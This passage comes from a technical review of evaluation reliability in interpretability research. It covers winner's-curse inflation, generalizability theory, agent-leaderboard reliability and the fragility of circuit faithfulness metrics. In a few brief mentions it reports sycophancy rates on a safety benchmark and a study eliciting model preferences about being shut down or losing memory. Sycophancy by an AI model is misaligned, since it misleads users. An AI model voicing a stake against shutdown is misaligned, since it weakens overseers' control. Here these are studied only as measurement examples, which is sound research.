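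This possibility affects a prominent line of circuit research. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. Pruning these models produced circuits roughly 16 times smaller than pruning ordinary models of similar quality, and ablating the circuits severely damaged performance. In 2026, a researcher replicated the work with small models trained on simple stories and again found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. The researcher then tested whether the circuits reflect what the models do.

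One test used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. This difference is some evidence that pruning picks up real structure, but a small, accurate circuit is not proof of a mechanism, since pruning also found one for the nonsense task.

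Another test used sentences like "When Mia fell, Leo helped", where the correct next word is "her". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so two rules fit equally well. One is to use the pronoun for the first name, and the other is to use the opposite of the pronoun for the second. For "When Mia fell, Rita helped", the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him". On such prompts, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in a choice between "him" and "her", so it can't be relying on the second rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different seeds, and 77 runs fitted their prompts well. Many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

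A set with both kinds of sentences would have caught this failure, but held-out mixed-gender sentences alone would not. Scoring only outputs could not have revealed some other faults, whatever the evaluation set. For example, one attention head attended mainly to the name in the full model but spread its attention evenly in the pruned one. Finding this difference required comparing the two models' activations.

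Different seeds sometimes give similar results. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) found highly consistent IOI circuits over five seeds in Llama-3.2-1B. However, runs with different seeds could agree because they all fit the same shortcut.

### Inflation measured elsewhere in machine learning

Hu and Tang measured this inflation by having a language model repeatedly rewrite its own instructions. In each round the model wrote four versions, and the best one was kept if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. Every round used the same questions, while the researchers tracked true accuracy on 600 others. In a preregistered study of four settings with eight seeds each, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. When a newer model started from instructions that were already good, scores on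 16 questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

The effect is smaller on public leaderboards, which use more questions. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that the top scores on 14 leaderboards are 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. The two largest estimates are for leaderboards with only 50 tasks. As a check, they repeatedly picked the top model on half the tasks and rescored it on the other half, where its score was 2.38 points lower on average.

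Brain imaging has the longest record, and its methods closely resemble probing. Researchers train a classifier on brain scans to predict a diagnosis or what a person is looking at. Because scans are expensive, they mostly use cross-validation, which splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, repeating until each part has been the test set. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) compiled 642 such studies, with a median of 89 samples. At about 100 samples, cross-validated accuracy was typically off by up to 10 points in either direction.

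Varoquaux also showed how analysts can exploit that error without meaning to. He took scans of a person viewing faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so that no method should beat 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. Their scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but the best reached 71% with four sessions.

In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) collected 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism. Larger studies tended to report lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size. To find a cause, the researchers generated noise with 50 features per person, picked the 10 most useful features and trained a classifier on them. When they picked the features using all the data and cross-validated only afterwards,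 accuracy was well above the 50% expected by chance, and some of the excess remained even at 1,000 samples. The excess disappeared when they kept the test data out of every step. Choosing features on the full data biased the results much more than tuning the classifier's settings did.

Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, examined the effects of small training sets and small test sets separately. With scans from 1,868 people, a classifier distinguished depressed patients from healthy people 61% of the time. When they tested a fixed classifier on random groups of 20, its accuracy ranged from 35% to 95%. Small training sets didn't cause such overestimates when the test set had 300 people. The errors went in both directions, but journals are more likely to publish high scores, so the literature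 becomes too optimistic. Even a researcher who tests only one classifier can contribute to this bias.

Later work suggests the warnings have had limited effect. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a systematic review, found that most studies had fewer than 100 participants and that many still chose features using the full data. *Structural and Functional Neuroimaging Biomarkers as Predictors of Psychosis Conversion* reviews classifiers with reported accuracies of 80% to 91%, but only one of these classifiers had been tested on an independent group. *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* examines a method for finding joint patterns in brain and behaviour. It reports a correlation of 1.00 in a sample of 50 people and −0.03 in new people. The inflation approached zero only in samples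 of more than 1,000 people.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

For almost a decade, researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the test set by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the 10,000 new images, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed despite the years of reuse.

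To explain the fall, they split it into three parts. Let A(S) be a classifier's accuracy on the old test set and A(D) its accuracy on the population behind that set, with S′ and D′ for the new ones:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The last bracket is chance error in the new set, at most about one point with 10,000 images. The first bracket is the effect of reuse. Newer classifiers lost less accuracy than older ones, although reuse should have made them lose more, since their designers had more results from the old images to work with. Each point gained on the old images corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a second dataset that the researchers rebuilt, the figure was 1.7 points.

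That leaves the middle bracket, a change in the population. Recht and colleagues tested this by drawing three sets from the same pool of candidate photographs, varying only how many annotators had to agree that a photograph matched its label. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points, and it was highest on the set with the most annotator agreement. Reuse could still account for an equal drop in accuracy across all classifiers, which this design can't detect.

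Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop in accuracy to another winner's curse. Recht and colleagues had matched new photographs to old ones by the share of annotators, about ten per image, who accepted the label. The new candidates were generally of lower quality, so a high score from ten annotators was often due to luck. With 40 annotators per image, average acceptance was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

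ImageNet offers only weak reassurance for circuit research because its test sets are much larger. If 1,000 equally good classifiers had a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the best score would be about 1.3 points too high on 10,000 images and almost 16 points too high on 50 prompts. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which performance often dropped between validation and test data, especially with about 1,000 observations or fewer. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) mentions a more extreme case, the ARC Prize for abstract reasoning puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

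### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to score the winner again on fresh examples. In the 20-circuit example, this adds 50 circuit evaluations to the original 1,000. The new score is unbiased but no more precise than before, and a margin of ±3 points would take about 680 fresh prompts. Hu and Tang report a similar trade-off when scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions. This took a tenth as much work as the search and removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Once someone uses the result on a fresh set to choose again, that set can no longer give an unbiased score for the new choice.

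When examples are scarce, nested cross-validation lets researchers use all of them. They set aside one part of the data, run the whole search on the rest, including the choice of layer, features and settings, and score the result on the part they set aside. They repeat this for every other part. Ten parts require ten full searches and produce ten circuits or probes that may differ, so the average score describes the search procedure and not any one of them.

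Researchers can also keep the original scores and correct for the number of candidates. To cover K candidates, they divide the permitted 5% risk by K. In Hoeffding's formula, the number of prompts needed for ±5 points then rises from 738 for one circuit to 1,337 for 20 and 2,120 for 1,000. This number grows slowly with K, but K must include abandoned attempts, and the correction is too strict when candidates are similar. It is impractical for pruning, because covering every possible circuit in GPT-2 small would take about 4.4 million prompts.

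Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation by resampling tasks and picking a new winner each time. In their split-half check, correcting for it reduced the average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The method needs every candidate's score on every task, and it can overcorrect when the true differences between candidates are about as large as the noise.

For pruning, a better control is to run the same search where it should fail, as the replication did with its nonsense task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such comparisons with randomised networks. Each control requires another full search, but researchers don't have to count the candidates, because the search has the same freedom to fit noise in both runs.

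Reusing a test set can occasionally make a claim of improvement safer. If a circuit was chosen for a score that was partly luck, a revised version has to beat that inflated score on the same prompts. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves that such a test keeps false upgrades within the stated error rate if the prompts are independent, the scores are pass or fail, and the revision was fixed without looking at the prompts. Revising a circuit after studying its failures on those prompts breaks the last condition.

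## Measuring reliability across prompts, tasks and domains

Scoring the winner on fresh prompts removes the bias from selection, but another fresh set might still put a different method first. Test designers have long had this problem, because a student's exam score depends partly on which questions the exam includes. Their theory of reliability separates real differences between students from differences due to the choice of questions. Researchers can apply the same theory to circuits, probes or explanation methods that they score on prompts.

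### True scores and errors

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, summarise the classical version of the theory. It treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average a method would get over all comparable sets of prompts, and the error is the difference between its score on this particular set and that average. "True" refers only to this average, so a method can have a definite true score even on a worthless test.

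If errors are unrelated to true scores, their variances add up. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

ρ = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)

Suppose researchers score many circuit-finding methods on the same 50 prompts, and the true scores and the errors each have a standard deviation of 5 points. Reliability is then 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.5. If the researchers repeated the test with 50 new prompts of the same kind, the two sets of scores would correlate at 0.5.

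This also provides a way to work backwards. Researchers can't observe true scores, but they can split their prompts into two sets and use the correlation between the resulting scores to estimate reliability. Together with the standard deviation of the observed scores, σ_X, it gives the standard error of measurement, which is the typical size of the error in one method's score:

SEM = σ_X √(1 − ρ)

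In the example, σ_X is 7.1 points and the SEM is 7.1 × √0.5 = 5 points, as it should be.

With k times as many comparable prompts, the true scores stay the same and the error variance falls to σ_E² / k. Substituting this into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Going from 50 prompts to 200 gives k = 4, so reliability rises from 0.5 to 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. Reaching 0.9 would take 450 prompts.

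The Spearman–Brown formula holds only if the new prompts resemble the old ones and their errors are independent. Prompts from a shared template have correlated errors, which break the second condition and also make their design effect large. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found a similar problem in results for more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. Whichever structure of underlying abilities they assumed, some test questions remained correlated in ways those abilities couldn't explain. Adding more such questions reduces the error by less than the formula predicts.

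### Why nearly equal methods are hard to rank

Reliability depends on how much the methods differ as well as on the prompts. Suppose the field improves until every method in the comparison is good, and the standard deviation of their true scores falls from 5 points to 1. On 200 prompts the SEM is still 2.5 points, but reliability falls from 0.8 to 1 / (1 + 6.25) = 0.14. Getting back to 0.8 would take 5,000 prompts.

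Including bad methods raises the reliability coefficient. If half the entries were random circuits scoring 40 points lower, reliability on the 200 prompts would be 0.98, although the test would be no better at ranking the good half. A high coefficient can therefore just mean that some of the methods compared were easy to beat. It helps to report the SEM as well, and to calculate reliability for the methods that someone might choose between.

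Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, make the same point about language model leaderboards. When the leading models have similar abilities, reliability falls however good the benchmark is, so they recommend re-estimating reliability as the set of competing models changes.

### One error term for each facet

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed from test theory in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* to study scores for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They treated each image as a rater and checked whether the scores ranked the mapping methods in the same order from image to image. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than expected by chance. They tested four mapping methods, with an edge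 detector as a baseline, and found that the scores could be too unreliable to give trustworthy rankings.

Images are only one of the conditions that can vary in such a test. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, replaces the single error E with a separate term for each facet, or condition of measurement that could have been different. In interpretability, the thing measured might be a circuit-finding method, and the facets might be prompts, domains, models and random seeds.

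If researchers test every method on the same prompts, drawn from several domains, they can break each score down as follows:

score = overall average + method + domain + prompt + (method × domain) + residual

The method term is how much better or worse a method is than the others across all domains. The domain and prompt terms are differences in difficulty that affect every method equally. The method × domain interaction term covers cases such as a method that does unusually well on news and badly on code. The residual covers whatever is specific to one method on one prompt.

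A hard domain lowers every score by the same amount, so it can't change the ranking. Only the last two terms can. With n_d domains and n_p prompts in each, the reliability of the ranking is

Eρ² = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_md² / n_d + σ_r² / (n_d n_p)),

where σ_m², σ_md² and σ_r² are the variances of the method term, the interaction and the residual. The symbol Eρ² is the usual one for this quantity, the generalizability coefficient.

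In an invented example, the method variance is 1, the method-by-domain variance is 1 and the residual variance is 20.

| Design | Total prompts | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts in one domain | 100 | 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.2) | 0.45 |
| 1,000 prompts in one domain | 1,000 | 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.02) | 0.50 |
| 10 prompts in each of ten domains | 100 | 1 / (1 + 0.1 + 0.2) | 0.77 |
| 100 prompts in each of ten domains | 1,000 | 1 / (1 + 0.1 + 0.02) | 0.89 |

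Spreading 100 prompts over ten domains raises reliability far more than writing 900 extra prompts for one domain. With a single domain, reliability can't exceed 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 however many prompts researchers add, because the interaction stays in the denominator at full size. The limit rises to 0.67 with two domains and 0.91 with ten.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that the reliability of 0.45 in the first row would rise to 0.89 with ten times as many prompts. This prediction is correct if the extra prompts come from nine new domains, but badly wrong if they come from the original domain.

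Researchers who have only one domain are unlikely to notice the ceiling. If they split their 100 prompts in half and compare the scores, a method that happens to suit the domain does well on both halves. They then mistake the interaction for real superiority and calculate a reliability of (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 0.2) = 0.91. This is the reliability of the ranking within that domain, while its reliability across domains is 0.45.

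In the theory, this choice is the difference between fixed and random facets. A facet is random if its conditions represent a larger set, and fixed if the claim concerns only those conditions. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for example, treats three families of prompts as a sample of the strategies people commonly use, which makes prompts a random facet. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that fixing a facet moves its interaction out of the error and into the true score. A paper that tests only GPT-2 small can treat the model as fixed if its conclusions are about GPT-2 small, but not if they are about language models in general.

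Peh and colleagues report that in exams that ask people to perform whole tasks, the interaction between person and task is usually large, and a dependable score takes many tasks. Interpretability scores need similar checks. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that evaluation choices such as the text corpus account for more of the variance in feature-explanation scores than the design of the SAE does. Reliability across random seeds should also be measured, since researchers usually just assume it, according to *Measured or Real?* (2026).

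### Estimating the variances and planning the next test

Researchers run a generalizability study, or G-study, to estimate the variances. They then use these estimates in a decision study, or D-study, to predict the reliability of designs they haven't run.

One way to do a G-study is to compare mean squares, which measure how much averages vary at each level of the data. In the design with ten prompts in each of ten domains, the expected mean squares are:

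- residual: σ_r² = 20
- method × domain: σ_r² + n_p σ_md² = 20 + 10 = 30
- method: σ_r² + n_p σ_md² + n_d n_p σ_m² = 20 + 10 + 100 = 130

Subtracting neighbouring lines and dividing the difference gives the variances. The interaction variance is (30 − 20) / 10 = 1, and the method variance is (130 − 30) / 100 = 1. With only one domain, researchers could not calculate the middle line separately, so they could not detect the interaction.

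Suppose the target reliability in the D-study is 0.8. Four domains would not be enough even with unlimited prompts per domain. Five domains need 80 prompts each, eight need 20 each, and 20 need 5 each. The best choice depends on how much work it takes to set up a new domain. If it takes as much work as writing 20 prompts, the total work is equivalent to writing 500 prompts for either five or 20 domains, and 320 prompts for eight.

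The D-study also has to match the kind of claim. The coefficient above concerns rankings, which is what a comparative claim needs. A claim such as "this method recovers 90% of the model's behaviour" concerns the score itself, and an easy set of domains would raise that score even if it left the ranking alone. For such claims, the theory adds the variances of domain difficulty and prompt difficulty, σ_d² and σ_p², to the error:

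Φ = σ_m² / (σ_m² + (σ_d² + σ_md²) / n_d + (σ_p² + σ_r²) / (n_d n_p))

If the domain variance is 3 and the prompt variance is 10, 100 prompts over ten domains have a Φ of 0.59, compared with 0.77 for the ranking. In a single domain, Φ is 0.19.

### What more tasks can and cannot fix on agent leaderboards

Hardy, Azam and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to AI agents on a large scale. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. A scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. A leaderboard score therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model, but most readers want to know about the model.

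The main data come from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 29,923 task attempts by 54 AI models using 13 scaffolds. Because only nine models appear on every benchmark and each benchmark has just two or three scaffolds, Hardy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model in which each attempt's odds of success depend on the AI model, task, scaffold, benchmark and their interactions. Their reliability figures are for differences in log-odds, so the figures only approximate the reliability of rankings by percentage score.

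They calculated reliability for two different objects. One is the complete system, a particular model with a particular scaffold. The other is the model alone, in which case an advantage that depends on the scaffold counts as error. These are the results for five of the nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | Same, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
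| Online-Mind2Web (web browsing) | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

All nine benchmarks rank systems reliably, but most rank models poorly. Adding tasks would hardly help, since the largest gain from unlimited tasks, on τ-bench Airline, is 0.097. The two benchmarks with the most tasks are among the worst for ranking models, while CORE-Bench Hard, with only 45 tasks, is the best.

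Switching scaffolds can also change how models rank. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the correlation between the rankings two scaffolds would produce on the same tasks ranges from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The lower estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577, because two scaffolds are too few to generalize from reliably.

Pooling benchmarks helps much more. For ranking models across different kinds of tasks, spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. A rough calculation shows where the gain comes from. Squaring their average estimates of the standard deviations gives a variance of 0.608 for models, 0.270 for model × benchmark, 0.130 for model × scaffold and 0.303 for the combination of all three. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks, the ceilings are:

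- one benchmark: 0.608 / (0.608 + 0.270 + 0.130 + 0.303) = 0.46
- nine benchmarks: 0.608 / (0.608 + 0.030 + 0.130 + 0.034) = 0.76

The biggest remaining error is now the scaffold term, so testing each model with three scaffolds would raise the second ceiling to about 0.88.

Breadth also saves money. The full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000, and Hardy and colleagues project that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. To check this, they repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random. The resulting rankings correlated with the full ranking at 0.93 on average, but the top model was the same in only 83% of draws.

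A new benchmark would add little, however, if it barely distinguished the models. When benchmarks were removed one at a time, losing CORE-Bench Hard did the most damage because it separates the models most clearly.

Their estimates of model ability had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with results on four outside benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of the leaderboard scores. This suggests that the analysis measures something that carries over to new tests. But three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and none of the four differences was statistically conclusive.

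All of this evidence concerns agents, so applying it to interpretability relies on an analogy. A circuit-finding method resembles a model, and the choice of ablation or text domain resembles a scaffold or benchmark. The same algebra applies in both settings, but the variances differ in size, and their sizes determine whether it is more useful to add prompts or domains. For example, if methods rank in nearly the same order in every domain, testing them in one domain is enough.

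Sometimes the facet that a study most needs to enlarge is the measuring instrument. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five formats for eliciting preferences to ask language models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing memory between conversations. A model's ranking of the outcomes generalised across formats with a coefficient of only 0.348. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. Repeating the same question in the same format would not have solved the problem. A similar study in interpretability could vary the definition of faithfulness or the type of ablation and check whether the same circuits still score highest.

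### When the reliability estimate is itself unreliable

A G-study needs enough methods to estimate how much methods differ, and adding prompts can't make up for having too few. For example, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) collected 60,112 scored responses from six models on four safety benchmarks, asking the questions directly and through three scaffolds. Gringras wanted to know whether an average over all these conditions would reliably rank the models by safety.

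One model lacked valid results on one benchmark, which left five models, four setups and four benchmarks. The estimated reliability was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Other reasonable analyses gave 0.00, 0.37 and 0.58, with similarly wide intervals. A projection to 8 setups and 12 benchmarks gave 0.51, but it uses the same uncertain variance estimates. Gringras concludes that the data can't justify using a single safety score to decide whether to deploy a model, but notes that they don't prove the true reliability is zero.

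The 60,112 responses didn't prevent this, because the variance between models was estimated from only five models. Even if researchers could observe the five models' true scores directly, and those scores were normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the variance would run from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. With 54 models, as in the leaderboard study, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.5 times the estimate. A comparison of five circuit-finding methods would have the same weakness as Gringras's analysis, even with a million prompts.

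Small studies can also produce negative variance estimates, even though a true variance can't be negative. Estimating the method variance involves subtracting the mean square for the interaction from the mean square for methods, so the estimate is negative when the mean square for methods is smaller. Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero. Hung does this too, but warns that the zero means the design can't separate the facet from noise, not that the facet has no effect.

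Researchers who only want to compare two particular methods can avoid estimating the variance between methods. They need the difference between the two scores and its standard error, which in the earlier notation is

√(2 × (σ_md² / n_d + σ_r² / (n_d n_p))).

In the invented example, this is 1.55 for 100 prompts in one domain and 0.77 for 100 prompts spread over ten domains. They still need several domains to measure how much the difference between the methods varies from one domain to the next.

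### Reliable scores for the wrong thing

A result is reliable if it would repeat, and valid if it supports the conclusion people draw from it. Tomsett and colleagues note that a measure must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability is not enough. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable and ranks people correctly, but it gives the wrong weight for each person.

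Gringras's study also shows that changing the format of a question can change what a score measures. One of the benchmarks tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 70 matched questions, five models avoided sycophantic answers 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice format and 53.3% of the time when they answered in their own words. The leading model also changed, from GPT-5.2 on multiple choice (57%, against 42% for Claude Opus 4.6) to Claude Opus 4.6 on open answers (75%, against 60% for GPT-5.2). Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones. Adding more multiple-choice questions would make the multiple-choice score more precise, but it would still measure behaviour in a format that chatbot users seldom use.

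Peh and colleagues describe two common threats to validity, which they take from the psychologist Samuel Messick. A test may omit part of what it should measure, as IOI templates omit most of the ways English can identify a recipient. Or scores may depend on something irrelevant, such as a shortcut that makes the questions easy. The pruned circuits that learned the wrong pronoun rule had this second problem, and testing their reliability over more mixed-gender prompts and random seeds would have revealed little wrong with them.

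Better evaluation sets can fix both of these problems by adding the missing kinds of sentences or by including prompts on which the shortcut fails. But they don't help when the score measures the wrong quantity. For example, a probe's accuracy doesn't show what the model uses, even if that accuracy is stable across domains, models and seeds.

It can be hard to tell what a score measures. Tomsett and colleagues examined two scores for the fidelity of a saliency map, meaning how well the map matches what the classifier does. One alters pixels cumulatively, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records how fast the classifier's confidence falls. The other alters pixels one at a time and correlates the change in confidence with the relevance the map assigns to each pixel. They found that the two scores did not measure the same underlying notion of fidelity. More images would have made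 each score more precise without showing which of them, if either, measured fidelity.

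## Circuit scores that depend on clean, uniform prompts

In 2022, Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit achieves 87% of GPT-2 small's performance on the task. Over prompts from their 15 templates, the model's logit for the correct name is on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the repeated name, and the circuit's average difference differs from the model's by 0.46, or 13%. The prompts are uniform and also easy for the model, which prefers the correct name in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts.

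Wang and colleagues already had evidence that such an average can mislead. They compared their circuit with a smaller, naive one that lacks several heads, including backup heads that copy the correct name only when the usual heads are removed. The naive circuit's average was within 0.1 of the model's, while the fuller circuit's was 0.46 away. But when they removed the same heads from the naive circuit and the model, the circuit often stopped working while the model did not. The fuller circuit stayed close to the model when they removed heads at random or by type. When they searched for the heads whose removal would create the largest gap between the fuller circuit and the model, they found gaps of up to 3.09 logits.

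### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit while varying details of the method. One detail is the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided:

E[circuit's difference] / E[model's difference]

The alternative is to divide on each prompt and then average:

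E[circuit's difference / model's difference]

Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.4 and 1.0. The first formula gives 4.4 / 4.5, or 98%. The second averages 85% and 200%, which gives 143%. If the model's difference on the second prompt were 0.01, that prompt alone would score 10,000%. Real IOI prompts also produce such scores, including a few in the tens of thousands of percent. For the IOI circuit, the second formula gives substantially higher scores than the first.

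The extreme values are weak evidence about the circuit, because they come from dividing by almost zero on prompts where the model gives competing answers nearly equal probability. The spread among ordinary prompts is more informative. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average partly because it overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others.

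The order of the names also affects the score. If John gives the drink, the correct name, Mary, comes first in a sentence that opens with "When Mary and John" and second in one that opens with "When John and Mary". The circuit scores consistently higher on the second kind, so the same circuit would get a different overall score if the proportions of the two kinds changed.

The score also depends on how many reference prompts, the ones with three unrelated names, are averaged for the mean ablation. Miller and colleagues estimate the original number at around seven per template, and about four are enough to reproduce the 87%. An average over only four prompts keeps half of the random variation between single prompts, including traces of their particular names. These traces can push the model towards particular wrong answers instead of just removing information. The circuit's score rises steadily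 as the reference set grows, so the small sample made the circuit look worse in this case, and adding reference prompts is a simple fix.

A circuit's score also depends on the kind of ablation, and more prompts would not settle which kind to use. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads, which leaves many connections outside the circuit intact. When Miller and colleagues ablated every connection outside the circuit, its median score rose well above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because ablating connections is the test that best matches the original claim.

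Miller and colleagues show why the choice of ablation matters, using a tiny network compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position in a text, the program outputs the share of earlier characters that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same in every input. Replacing its activation with the value from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection is not part of the circuit under that ablation, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information, so under zero ablation the connection is essential. Earlier tests of three search methods had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, although the methods searched by substituting activations from other inputs, and all three seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit defined by the methods' own ablation as the correct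 answer, all three recovered it perfectly. Testing on more inputs would not have resolved the disagreement, because position is constant across all of them.

### Looking for the worst prompts

An average can also hide rare failures. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from its model. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that model and circuit give to every possible next token t:

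D = Σ p_model(t) × ln[p_model(t) / p_circuit(t)]

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If the model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 5 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of about 1 in 150.

For each task, they drew 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones and tested all one million pairs. In each test, the circuit ran on the clean prompt while every connection outside it carried activations from the corrupted one. Besides IOI, they tested the docstring circuit, which predicts the name of the next argument in a Python function's documentation, and the greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

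| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The greater-than circuit holds up best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matches the model's. Those cases pair a late year such as 94, which few two-digit numbers exceed, with a corrupted prompt that allows almost any number, so a large divergence is unsurprising.

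For IOI, many of the worst cases involve a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The dataset contains only eight objects, so the test might have missed failures caused by others. For docstring, seven of the ten worst cases share one corrupted prompt, which has an argument called "file". The circuit tends to predict "file" even though the clean prompt doesn't contain it.

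This is a harsher test than the original one. In the standard IOI data, a clean prompt and its corrupted version differ only in the names, but here the place and object could differ too. Some of the divergence may come from information about an unrelated object entering through the ablated connections. That would also help explain why even the mean divergence is high for a circuit whose published score is 87%. Another reason is that the KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, not just two names.

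The paper also calculates how many samples are needed to put an upper limit on the bad cases. A simple limit is the largest divergence in the sample. It falls below the true 95th percentile only if all n independent draws do, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. With 59 draws this is just under 5%, so the largest of 59 values is an upper limit for the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. A limit for the 99th percentile at the same confidence requires 299 draws.

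But the largest value is a loose limit because it may lie far above the percentile. A tighter limit for the 95th percentile uses the value at the 96th percentile of the sample and requires 1,282 draws. A similarly tight limit for the 99.9th percentile, at 99.9% confidence, requires 31,236. The million pairs also provide less information than a million independent draws because they reuse the same 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts.

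### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three expectations about circuits into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should score higher than the model on about half of the prompts and lower on the other half. They allowed the share to lie between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
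- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit.

Two circuits in compiled networks, where the right answer is known, passed all three tests. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. The docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. A circuit for induction, which continues a repeated sequence as it went before, passed the independence and minimality tests.

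These are strict standards, and a circuit that fails them can still have value. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the IOI and greater-than circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But both circuits include connections they don't need. Removing about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, or about half of those in the greater-than circuit, hardly changed how well either one matched the model.

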